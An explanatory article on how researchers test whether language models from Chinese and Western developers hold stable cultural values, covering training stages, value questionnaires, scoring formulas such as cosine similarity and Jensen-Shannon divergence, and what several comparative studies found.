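# Do AI models from Chinese and Western developers hold stable values across cultures? How to test it and what the tests have found

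## What is being compared: developers, cultures and values

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and most of the leading ones come from companies in the United States and China. People all over the world use them to draft letters, check facts or ask what to do about a difficult parent. Advice about a parent can't avoid favoring one value over another, such as family duty over personal freedom, and people in different countries weigh these values differently. Since about 2023, researchers have been giving language models the questionnaires that social scientists use to study human values, and comparing the answers with those of people in particular countries. They want to know whose values the answers reflect, whether models from Chinese and American companies differ, and whether the answers stay the same when someone changes a question's language, its wording or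 the conversation before it.

In this work, a model's "values" are the pattern in its answers and choices, regardless of what, if anything, lies behind that pattern. "Cultural alignment" means how closely a model's answers or choices match those of a named human population, and the "reference population" is the survey sample that stands for that population. Other work uses these terms differently. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines cultural alignment as the process of bringing a system into line with its users' beliefs, values and norms, which is more a goal than a measurement.

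### How a model is made, and where values can get in

Training begins with pretraining. The developer has the model predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. Values can enter at this stage through what people wrote and the language they wrote it in. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from the web archive Common Crawl that about half of the text on the web is in English. A developer in Beijing who wants as much text as possible will therefore train the model on a great deal of English-speaking opinion.

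Next comes fine-tuning, a much smaller round of training on chosen examples, typically requests paired with good replies. The people who choose the examples also choose, intentionally or not, the attitudes those examples convey. Masoud and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, one tuned for chat in English and the other in Chinese. They assigned each version different nationalities and asked how proud it was of its nationality. The Chinese-tuned version answered "very proud" every time. The English-tuned version was "not very proud" as an American and gave no answer as a Chinese or an Arab. So fine-tuning can change answers about values, though this comparison is weak evidence. The Chinese-tuned version also answered that it was never happy as a Chinese person or an Arab, and both versions tended to repeat similar replies across different questions.

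Most chatbots then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. The raters' own values can affect this training, and so can the company's written instructions to them. Companies commonly tell raters to prefer harmless replies. Haslett and colleagues point out that avoiding harm is close to what one of the standard questionnaires measures as "care", so this training could push models towards high care scores whichever country their developers work in. Chinese developers also have to follow state content rules, which influence their models in other ways.

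Distillation can be part of more than one of these stages. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes it in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and adds that leading companies routinely do this with their own models. The weaker model may pick up the stronger one's opinions along with its skills.

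How much of this has happened between the two countries is disputed. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), later accused six Chinese companies, including those three, in a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that developers everywhere distil, including American ones, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Researchers said the evidence was lacking for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in particular (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

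For a study of values, the legal dispute matters less than the fact that outsiders cannot see how a model was trained. Haslett and colleagues suggest English web text, harmlessness training and distillation as possible reasons for the answers they recorded, but acknowledge that they are speculating. They add that distillation would be an incomplete explanation, because it leaves open where the teacher model got its values.

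### What the origin labels tell you, and what they leave open

The labels "China-origin" and "Western-origin" refer to where a model's developer is based. They do not establish the language of the training text, the nationality of the raters, or the model the developer started from.

That last gap is wider than it looks, because many developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download a model and train it further. For example, Meta built the base model for Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct, and other developers added training in Chinese. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance*, group it with the Chinese models but describe it as "Western architecture with enhanced Chinese training". Both descriptions are fair. But if such a model gives answers close to those of Chinese respondents, that is evidence about the added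 training and is little evidence of what companies in China do when they build a model from scratch.

Western companies also build on Chinese models. The American firm Cursor confirmed that its coding model Composer 2 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. Chen (2026) reported in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* that Harvey, a legal AI company in San Francisco, built its first in-house model on Kimi K3. Both products count as Western if models are classified by where their developers are headquartered.

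Mistral is a French company, so its models are Western but not American. Liu and colleagues count them as Western, while Haslett and colleagues compare only Chinese and American companies and so leave Mistral out. The first study's findings about "Western models" and the second's about "American models" therefore cover slightly different groups. The human data have the same problem, since no survey sample represents the West as a whole. When Liu and colleagues compare a Mistral model with a Western population, that population is American.

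Each label also covers a varied group of developers. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and Meituan is a food delivery company. The American frontier is mostly three firms. The sample that Haslett and colleagues used is similarly uneven. Its ten American models come from four companies and its ten Chinese models from seven, counting Baichuan as a separate firm, which it is, although the study's table credits its model to Baidu. Models from one company probably share data and methods, so the twenty models amount to fewer than twenty independent cases.

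### The questionnaires

Five instruments come up again and again. All of them were built for people.

The World Values Survey covers people's views on religion, family, politics, migration and other topics in many countries. Its seventh wave has 290 items. In one set, respondents rate how far actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

The Values Survey Module of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede is much shorter. Its 2013 version has 24 questions on values and six on the respondent's background. It scores countries, not individuals, on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence.

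The second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ-2, has 36 statements that respondents rate from 1 to 5 according to how well each describes them. One is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country." The statements cover care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

GLOBE, the Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness project, surveyed about 17,000 managers in 62 societies. It asked them how their society is and how it should be, and the two answers often differ.

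The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values sorts human motives into ten broad kinds, such as security, achievement, tradition and self-direction. Several questionnaires measure these ten values.

Questionnaires written for people do not always suit AI models. Two of Hofstede's questions are about the respondent's own recent mental and physical health. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) entered the middle option on both for every model in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*. Both answers count towards the uncertainty avoidance score, so this fixed part of the score before any model answered. Questionnaire answers may also have little to do with what a model does when someone brings it a real problem. However, Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues in which models' scores on a Schwartz questionnaire strongly predicted their responses to mental-health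 dilemmas. That study covered only one domain and used written dilemmas rather than real problems.

### What "stable" can mean

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to turn down a job abroad to stay near her ageing mother, and the chatbot leans towards advising her to stay.

Wording stability is whether a model's answers stay the same when someone rephrases a question without changing its meaning. Suppose a woman asks whether she should turn down a job to stay near her mother, and the model leans towards yes. If she asks instead whether she should take the job and live far from her mother, the model should still lean towards staying, so its answer should change from "yes" to "no".

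Step stability is whether value preferences stay the same over a series of linked decisions. Suppose she stays, then her mother needs money, then a brother offers to help on unfair terms, then a second job comes up. At the fourth decision, the chatbot's advice may still put family first, or it may have shifted towards her career. Such a shift is hard to judge because the facts have changed, and a sensible adviser might change their advice too.

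Version stability is whether a model's value preferences stay the same from one release to the next. A year later, after the company has replaced the model behind the chatbot, she types the original question again, word for word, and the chatbot tells her to go.

Cross-cultural generalisation is whether alignment achieved for one culture, or for one set of questions, carries over to others. For example, a developer might tune a chatbot until its advice about ageing parents matches what people in China say. That does not guarantee that its advice will match what people in Egypt say about ageing parents, or what people in China say about divorce.

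A model can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. It can also be perfectly stable without matching any human population. Most early studies could not have detected the difference because they used static evaluation, which asks each question once, with no history or follow-up. Dynamic evaluation follows the same model through linked questions, conversation turns or successive versions.

Cultural framing is anything in a prompt that points to a culture, chiefly its language or a nationality given to the model. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Chinese citizen. If a chatbot's advice moves towards family duty when the conversation switches to Chinese, people will disagree about whether the model is adapting to its user, has no settled view, or is relying on stereotypes. Haslett and colleagues treat movement towards the matching population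 as successful steering. That standard is reasonable if the aim is to represent people in a given country, but strange if the aim is a model with values of its own. The phrase "stable values across cultures" covers both aims.

### From a Western skew to a fair comparison

Early studies mostly found that language models answered like Westerners. In 2023, Atari and colleagues found that GPT models, made by the American company OpenAI, answered the World Values Survey more like people from countries culturally close to the United States. Liu and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues as finding that all the major models had values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

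Masoud and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to answer Hofstede's questions as a person from the United States, China or an Arab country, and checked whether the answers put the three countries in the right order on each dimension. GPT-4 misplaced the United States on all six dimensions and China on two. This is only weak evidence against a Western skew, because a model guessing at random would misplace any one country about two times in three, and with so few dimensions, chance could produce a gap of this size.

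The larger problem was that, as Haslett and colleagues observe, almost all the evidence for a Western skew came from American models. American companies might be building in American values, or the usual way of making a language model might produce such values wherever the company is based. Testing more American models cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhong and colleagues did include two sizes of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, alongside Llama 2 and a Mistral model, but they were studying prompts, languages and model size and did not set out to compare countries. They found that size affected the answers more than model family did, so differences between a large American model and a small Chinese one may come from size rather than country.

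A fairer comparison between Chinese and Western models became possible in early 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as American ones at much lower cost (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Cheaper, open and intelligent*). The studies by Haslett and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues both came out later that year.

Chinese developers now lead in open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight scores on a common index on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Use of Chinese models has also spread. Chan and O'Brien describe American companies switching to them to cut costs, and Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for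 AI models, on which Chinese models had drawn more weekly use than American ones for 19 weeks running by early September. The values in these models therefore already reach many people outside China. The published comparisons have not kept up with new releases. The newest Moonshot model that Haslett and colleagues tested was Kimi K2, and the company has since released K2.5, K3 and K3.1 Pro.

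## Choosing the survey, the human sample and the score

An evaluator has to choose a survey, a group of people to compare the model with, and a formula that turns two sets of answers into one number. These choices can decide the result. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) scored several models on Hofstede's questionnaire, where a smaller total means a closer match. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The paper put DeepSeek-V3 68.5 points from the United States and its successor, V3.1, 76.25 points away. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), by the same researchers, used the same questionnaire but put V3 97.1 points away and V3.1 52.13, which reverses the order. One paper simulated 20 respondents per condition and the other 50. The papers also covered different models and countries, which can affect the scoring, so it is hard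 to say what caused the reversal.

### The survey and the people who answered it

Haslett and colleagues used only the 19 World Values Survey items on whether an action can be justified. They chose these partly because the items share one scale, which makes the answers easy to compare, and partly because the survey has no Chinese answers to some other questions, such as those on security and political regimes. They compared the models with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. The human sample for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire was much smaller, with 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents.

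Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, took 39 items from the same survey, ten of them chosen because answers varied especially widely between countries. This suited their aim of detecting effects of language and cultural framing, but it makes countries look further apart than a random selection would. They also noticed that the survey's official translations sometimes differ in meaning. The English item is about "having casual sex", while the German version, translated back, is about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one is about sex outside marriage. Part of any gap between Egyptian and American answers may therefore come from the translation.

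Models may also have memorised the survey's questions and results, which are public and go back decades. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, think this is highly likely for current models. If so, a model could match Americans by recalling how Americans answered. The paper instead uses the 2023–2024 wave of the European Social Survey, which probably reduces the problem without removing it, since that survey has been running since 2002.

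Hofstede's project began with employees of one large international company. It scores only whole countries, so the published figures don't show how much people within a country disagree.

### Turning answers into a score

Haslett and colleagues treat each set of answers as a list of numbers and measure the angle between two lists. They first standardise the answers, which means subtracting the respondent's own average from each one and dividing by the respondent's own standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread). If xᵢ and yᵢ are the standardised answers of a person and a model to question i, then

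cosine similarity = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Standardising removes a respondent's tendency to rate everything high or low, so the score reflects what they value relative to other things. But it also ignores the overall level of the ratings. Someone who rates three actions 8, 9 and 10 for justifiability gets a similarity of 1 with someone who rates them 1, 2 and 3, even though the first person finds nearly everything acceptable and the second finds almost nothing acceptable.

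For Hofstede's questionnaire, Luther and Brown add up the gaps on the six dimensions:

distance = Σ |model's score − country's score|

They call a match "strong" if the average gap is at most 15 points (a total of 90 across the six dimensions) and "soft" if it is between 15 and 20. A total doesn't show how the gaps are spread, since six gaps of 10 and a single gap of 60 both add up to 60. *CulFiT* (2025), a method for training culturally aware models, squares the gaps on the same dimensions, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 24.5 for the six small gaps and 60 for the single large one.

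Both of these scores work with one answer or one average per question. Other scores compare whole distributions. Let pᵢ be the share of people who choose option i and qᵢ the share of the model's answers that do. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This score is zero when the two distributions are identical. It depends on which distribution comes first, and becomes infinite if the model never picks an option that some people pick. That happens often, because models tend to give the same answer repeatedly. Evaluators can avoid infinite scores by adding a small number to every option's share, but the size of that number then affects the score.

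The Jensen-Shannon divergence solves this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, A = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖A) + ½ KL(Q‖A)

With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Evaluators can subtract it from 1 so that higher means closer.

Suppose people split 40/30/20/10 over options 1 to 4, which gives a mean answer of 2.0. A model that always picks option 2 also has a mean of 2.0, so comparing the means shows perfect agreement. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) instead compares each distribution with the average of the two, which is 20/65/10/5. The people's divergence from that average is 0.365 and the model's is 0.621. The JSD is the mean of these, 0.493, which makes the similarity (1 − JSD) about 0.51. The model matches the people's average answer but almost none of their spread, so its distributional fit is poor.

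The table adds two more imaginary models and a score that Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, call soft accuracy. Soft accuracy compares one answer from the model with one person's answer and gives partial credit for near misses. To calculate it, divide the gap between the two answers by the largest possible gap and subtract the result from 1.

| Model's behaviour | Gap between means | 1 − JSD | Average soft accuracy |
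|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks option 2 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Always picks option 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Splits 40/30/20/10, like the people | 0 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Each of the three scores ranks the models differently. The perfect copy of the population comes last on soft accuracy because a random draw from the population is further from a random person's answer, on average, than a safe middle answer is. "Always 1" gets a better Jensen-Shannon score than "always 2" because more people chose option 1. The Jensen-Shannon score doesn't depend on the order of the options, so if everyone had picked option 1, a model that always chose 2 and a model that always chose 4 would both score zero.

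Even this one score has several versions, and a published figure means little unless the evaluator says which one it is. With natural logarithms, the 0.51 in the example becomes 0.66. Some software reports the square root of the divergence, which would make the score 0.30.

### Hofstede's missing constants

Each of Hofstede's dimensions combines four questions. For power distance, the formula is

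35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

where m07 is the average answer to question 7, and so on. The constant C moves every score on the dimension up or down by the same amount, usually to bring the scores into a range from 0 to 100. Hofstede's team published the country scores but, as Bulté and Rigouts Terryn point out, not the constants behind them. Without those, nobody can place a model's score on the same scale as a country's.

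Luther and Brown chose their own constants based on the range of scores their models produced, so adding or dropping a model can change the distances of all the others. In their results, GPT-4, when asked in English with no country named, was 127.75 points from China and 191.75 from the United States. Changing only the constant for long-term orientation, from 44 to 0, would make those distances 153.75 and 147.75, so the same answers would put GPT-4 closer to the United States.

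Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to get around the problem in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* by rescaling the models' scores to run from 0 to 100, but this does not recover the original constants. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that their models' scores covered far more than 100 points, so no constant could have brought them all into the 0 to 100 range. They set the constants to zero and used correlations. A likely reason for the wide range is that a model can give the same extreme answer every time, while the average of thousands of people rarely reaches the end of a scale.

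The cleanest solution is to compare a model only with itself, as Asseri and Asseri (2026) did in *Calibrated to Whom?*. They gave a model called JEV matched Saudi and American personas and subtracted one set of scores from the other, which cancels the constant that both contain. They then compared the result with the published difference between Saudi Arabia and the United States. In English, the difference between JEV's personas covered 87% of the published difference along its direction, but still missed it by 62% of its size, mostly because long-term orientation moved the wrong way. Reporting only the 87% would have made the match look much better than it was. The method shows how a model's answers change when the prompt names a nationality, but not which country's people the model resembles when the prompt names none.

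Removing the constants doesn't make the human samples comparable either. Asseri and Asseri note that, according to Hofstede's own manual, scores are comparable only between samples that match on everything except nationality, and new scores are not comparable with the published ones. Twenty runs of a chatbot don't match any national sample, so by the manual's rules the summed distance between a model and a country is not a valid measurement.

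The six scores also contain less information than they seem to. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, the average answers to ten of the 24 questions varied by less than 1.05 points on a five-point scale across all models and nationalities. Luther and Brown say that most of the differences on each dimension came from one or two questions.

### What the model was asked, and whether it answered

Like Hofstede's health questions, his questions about how often you feel nervous and how proud you are of your country suit a language model badly. To make sure they got answers, Luther and Brown changed "do you feel" to "does the average person feel". The question is then about other people instead of the respondent, and the answer may be different, since a thrifty person may well believe that most people are not thrifty.

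The change made nine of the 24 questions about the average person: all four behind the indulgence score, three of the four behind long-term orientation and two of the four behind uncertainty avoidance. The indulgence score, at least, therefore reflects how models describe the average person. The study also used a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the questions, to have each model answer as an average person, so even the unchanged questions may not show the model's own leaning.

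Leaving the questions unchanged also causes problems, because Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that models switch between answering as a human and answering as an AI. When asked how important leisure is in its life, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI has no need of leisure. The researchers dropped all answers to prompts that named no perspective, except when counting refusals. They therefore analysed how models answer when told to reply as a person, which is reasonable to study but is not the same as a model's default values.

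Refusals cause a less visible bias. Haslett and colleagues excluded five of their 20 models from the main World Values Survey comparison because each refused at least one item, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts. When the prompt assigned a nationality, more models answered, and they excluded only three. The two analyses therefore cover different sets of models. Luther and Brown dropped Google's Gemini models from *The American Ghost in the Machine* because they gave so many unrelated replies in preliminary tests.

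Refusals also vary by language. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn told GPT-4 to reply as a human, it gave a usable answer 91% of the time in English and 36% of the time in Farsi. A difference between its English and Farsi scores could come partly from which questions it answered. One remedy is to keep only the questions that every model answered. Wightman and colleagues did this and lost eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or particular institutions. One might expect values to differ on those questions, so dropping them makes the comparison fairer but narrower.

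An evaluator must also decide what counts as the answer. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The evaluator can read the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" at the point where the answer would begin, which gives a full distribution from a single run, or have the model write its answer many times and count the results. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn chose written answers. They cite earlier work in which the first-token probabilities and the written answer disagreed more than half the time for some models. They add that different scripts break into tokens differently, which makes comparisons across languages harder. JEV avoids the mismatch between probabilities and written answers because it returns only a probability for each option, but few models work like that.

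Whichever method an evaluator uses, a model's answers vary for different reasons than a population's do. Luther and Brown set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to its maximum so that repeated runs would vary as people do. But 20 runs differ because each draws at random from one model's probabilities, while 20 people differ because they have lived different lives. Nothing in the method makes the two kinds of variation alike, though they can look alike on a chart.

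Wightman and colleagues accept that multiple-choice answers are an imperfect stand-in for values and call for more natural tests. The survey scores are useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about the advice a model will give.

### Why a country is not one profile

The comparisons so far have treated "Americans" and "Chinese people" as single points and measured how close a model is to each. Wightman and colleagues, at Ghent University, tested how much this leaves out. They compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey from 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model each question 20 times in English and took its most common answer. For each pair of model and respondent, they scored how close the two answers were on the response scale, then averaged the scores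 over the 45 survey items that all the models had answered. Some of these items were alternative wordings of the same question.

The models were closer to people who were more educated, richer and less religious. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between people who said they lived most comfortably on their income and those who said they lived least comfortably was 0.0385. The gap was about 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims, and under 0.01 between men and women. The largest gap was between countries, with Swedes scoring 0.09 higher than Bulgarians.

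Nationality carries information that social characteristics such as education, income and religion don't. To test whether Sweden simply has more of the kinds of people whom models match, the researchers reweighted each country's respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of these characteristics. The differences between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

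However, country accounted for only part of the variation in how closely a model matched individual respondents. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of that variation, depending on the model, which was at least as much as all 15 social characteristics, including religion and income, explained together. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

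The choice of questions also affected how much country explained. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, it explained much less on the 21 more abstract questions, which are based on Schwartz's theory, than on the full set. The full set also includes questions on topics such as climate change and gay rights, where national politics and media may have more influence. An evaluator can therefore make nationality look more or less important by choosing abstract or topical questions.

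The Ghent study is better at comparing groups of people than at ranking models. Mistral Large tends to pick the middle of the scale, and it had the second-highest overall score of the ten models. The table above shows how middle answers can earn a high score. The published margins of error are tiny because the sample of people is so large, but they leave out the models' own inconsistency. For DeepSeek V4, the published 95% interval runs from 0.6079 to 0.6088. When the researchers also allowed for the model's inconsistency, it ran from 0.594 to 0.650, about 60 times as wide. The differences between groups of people remained when the researchers made the same allowance. The study has no Chinese respondents, so it can't show whether DeepSeek's models match people in China.

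Disagreement within a country also affects comparisons between China and the United States. Haslett and colleagues found that, on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average Chinese profile was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. The models' lean towards Americans was much larger, but readers need this human baseline to know how much of it to discount.

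### Better average alignment, less variety

If people within a country differ this much, a model that gives everyone from that country the same answer misses those differences, even if the answer is the most common one. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model to match survey answers can cause this. They fine-tuned six small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then prompted the models to answer as other respondents to the survey, describing each person by country, sex, age, education and other details.

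They used soft accuracy to measure both alignment, which is how closely the model's answers matched those of the people it was imitating, and diversity, which is how much its answers differed between personas from different countries. Fine-tuning raised alignment for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but it also lowered every model's diversity, from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. The human respondents' diversity was 37.9. In one version of Gemma-2, alignment rose by about two points while diversity dropped from 17.5 to 0.5, so the model gave nearly the same answers whichever country the persona came from.

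For example, on a question about attending religious services, the fine-tuned models mostly gave the most common human answer, which 39% of people had chosen. One version of Qwen-3 instead favoured an answer that only 6% of people had given. Across all the questions, human answers covered an average of 3.61 different options, while the fine-tuned models used close to one.

Part of this result follows from the score, because soft accuracy rewards a model for giving the safest answer. A model can therefore gain points by dropping the variety that real people show. The finding is also about what fine-tuning does to small models. When Zhang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with one another, they found no significant relationship between alignment and diversity, so a high alignment score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost its variety. An evaluator has to measure the spread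 of answers separately.

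## Comparing models by where their developer is based

If developers pass on the values of their own country, models from Chinese companies should answer surveys more like Chinese people than models from American companies do. Haslett and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with ten models from each country, and found that all twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Other researchers have found that Chinese and American models differ in much the same way as Chinese and American people. Most of the numbers behind these seemingly incompatible results are consistent with each other.

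### Ten Chinese and ten American models

Each model answered the MFQ-2 and the 19 World Values Survey items on whether an action can be justified. The researchers asked the questions in English and in Chinese. In each language, they told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or didn't mention nationality. They ran each survey 20 times in each of these six conditions and averaged the answers to each item.

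For the main comparison they used only the runs with no nationality. They compared Chinese respondents with a model's answers in Chinese, and American respondents with its answers in English, which should help a model resemble Chinese people if language makes any difference. They calculated the cosine similarity between every respondent and every model, then fitted a regression:

similarity = b₀ + b₁N + b₂O + b₃(N × O)

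N is ½ for a Chinese respondent and −½ for an American, and O is ½ for a Chinese model and −½ for an American one. So b₁ is how much more similar the models are to Chinese people than to Americans, and b₃ is how much that difference changes when the developer is Chinese instead of American.

On the World Values Survey, b₁ was −.30 and b₃ was .03, so American models were about .315 less similar to Chinese people than to Americans, and Chinese models about .285 less similar. The Chinese models' lean toward Americans was thus about a tenth smaller. On the MFQ-2, the models' similarity to the two populations differed by about .175, and the developer's country made no detectable difference to that gap.

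Only the MFQ-2 results cover all 20 models. Because of the refusals described earlier, the main World Values Survey comparison included eight Chinese models and seven American ones. DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4 are missing from that survey's results altogether because they kept refusing to answer some items, even when the prompt gave them a nationality.

Prompting a model in a population's own language also raised its similarity to that population, by .042 on the World Values Survey and .017 on the MFQ-2. Assigning it a matching nationality raised similarity by .038 and .014. Haslett and colleagues describe the American lean as only slightly reduced, which understates the effect a little. Switching to Chinese brings a model closer to Chinese people and also takes it further from Americans, so the gap changes by twice the coefficient. Going from English with an American nationality to Chinese with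 a Chinese nationality would narrow the .30 gap on the World Values Survey by about .16, or roughly half. The American lean would remain, but the user's prompt affects it much more than where the developer is based.

### The questions behind the American lean

To find out which questions contributed to the gap, the researchers recalculated it after removing one moral foundation or one survey item at a time. On the MFQ-2, only removing care narrowed the gap, by .056, or about a third. Americans and models gave care their highest ratings, while Chinese respondents rated it about average. Chinese and American models did not differ detectably in this. Removing authority or loyalty widened the gap, so the models' answers were less American on those two foundations than overall.

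Four items on the World Values Survey stood out. The models and the American respondents found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits less justifiable. Abortion and divorce had smaller effects in the same direction as homosexuality. Removing homosexuality, the most influential item, narrowed the gap by only .028 from the .278 measured in this second analysis. The American lean therefore doesn't depend on any single question, though most of the influential ones concern sex and family life.

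Homosexuality was also the only item on which the developer's country made a significant difference. Chinese models rated it slightly more justifiable than American models did, the opposite of what we would expect if models copied their home country's values.

### How far to trust the result

The World Values Survey analysis covers 5,165 people and 15 models, and its regression treats each of the more than 77,000 pairs of respondent and model as a separate observation. This makes its margins of error look tiny. But if one company's model happens to lean less towards Americans, thousands of pairs shift together, so a comparison of developers depends on the number of models, which is only 15. Whatever its p-value, the .03 difference between Chinese and American models could easily reflect which models the researchers happened to pick. A better test would calculate one gap for each model and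 compare the eight Chinese gaps with the seven American ones.

This objection weakens the main finding much less. On the MFQ-2, the models of all 11 companies lean the same way, which would be unlikely to happen by chance even if some of those companies share training methods.

A second problem is that, as the previous section noted, even the average Chinese answers on the MFQ-2 were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents. This can happen if Chinese respondents disagree more among themselves or answer less consistently, because almost any fixed set of answers would then look closer to Americans. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the average Chinese answers did, so the problem explains only part of the MFQ-2 gap. The World Values Survey results are better evidence,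 despite covering fewer models, because the average Chinese answers there were closer to Chinese individuals.

Neither survey shows that the models closely resemble Americans in absolute terms. Average similarity to individual respondents, across both countries and all the prompts that assigned a nationality, was .43 on the World Values Survey and .21 on the MFQ-2, where 1 is a perfect match. Models also don't necessarily match China's population poorly compared with other populations worldwide. *Whose Values Prevail?*, by Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, found a bias towards Western populations but also found that models represented East Asia and Russia relatively well.

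### Studies in which the developer's country matters

*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-stage audit in which Western models consistently put individualistic values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favored values about relationships, such as harmony. Kan, He and colleagues call the contrast stark and attribute it to "cultural imprinting", first in pretraining and then in training on human feedback. Xuelin Liu and colleagues had found a similar contrast in a 2024 study, which Haslett and colleagues discuss. GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values, while the Chinese models ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist ones. The 2024 study's only human sample was 30 Chinese university students, whom the researchers treated as a stand-in for Westerners.

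The most detailed evidence on this side comes from *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which had models write about decisions as well as fill in a questionnaire. It tested four American models (Claude, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and four Chinese ones (GLM-4, Qwen-14b and two versions of Ernie). The questionnaire was the GLOBE survey of managers, and its results were hard to interpret because GLM-4 gave high ratings to nearly everything. The researchers put more trust in the answers to 900 open-ended prompts, 100 for each of GLOBE's nine dimensions.

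In one prompt, a professor can give a bonus point to each student who submits a course evaluation, or to the whole class if enough students do. All four American models chose the individual reward, while GLM-4, Qwen and Ernie 3.5 chose the group reward. Across all the prompts, the two groups of models differed significantly on seven of the nine dimensions. For example, Chinese models scored higher on both kinds of collectivism and lower on gender equality. On in-group collectivism and humane orientation (how far a society rewards kindness and generosity), the Chinese models' average was statistically indistinguishable from that of Chinese managers.

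Four language models, two from each country, scored the written answers. Two of them, GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0, were also among the models being tested. The researchers fitted a formula to predict human ratings from the four models' scores. Its weights were .619 for GPT-4, .433 for Claude, −.016 for Ernie and .014 for Qwen, so in practice the two American models did the scoring. The formula predicted human ratings well on answers that the researchers had held back. It also subtracted .372 from the score of every answer in Chinese, the language in which the Chinese models answered. This deduction is larger than some of the reported differences between the two groups of models.

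Statements that people argue about are a more natural test than a management survey. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) uses 281 of them from the debating site Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". The researchers asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 in English, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 in Chinese, to weigh the arguments and then agree or disagree. The same four models had already labeled what agreeing with each statement implied on Hofstede's dimensions, and people checked a sample of the labels. The American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned and the Chinese models didn't, which the researchers interpreted as greater acceptance of hierarchy in the Chinese models. They conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where they were built.

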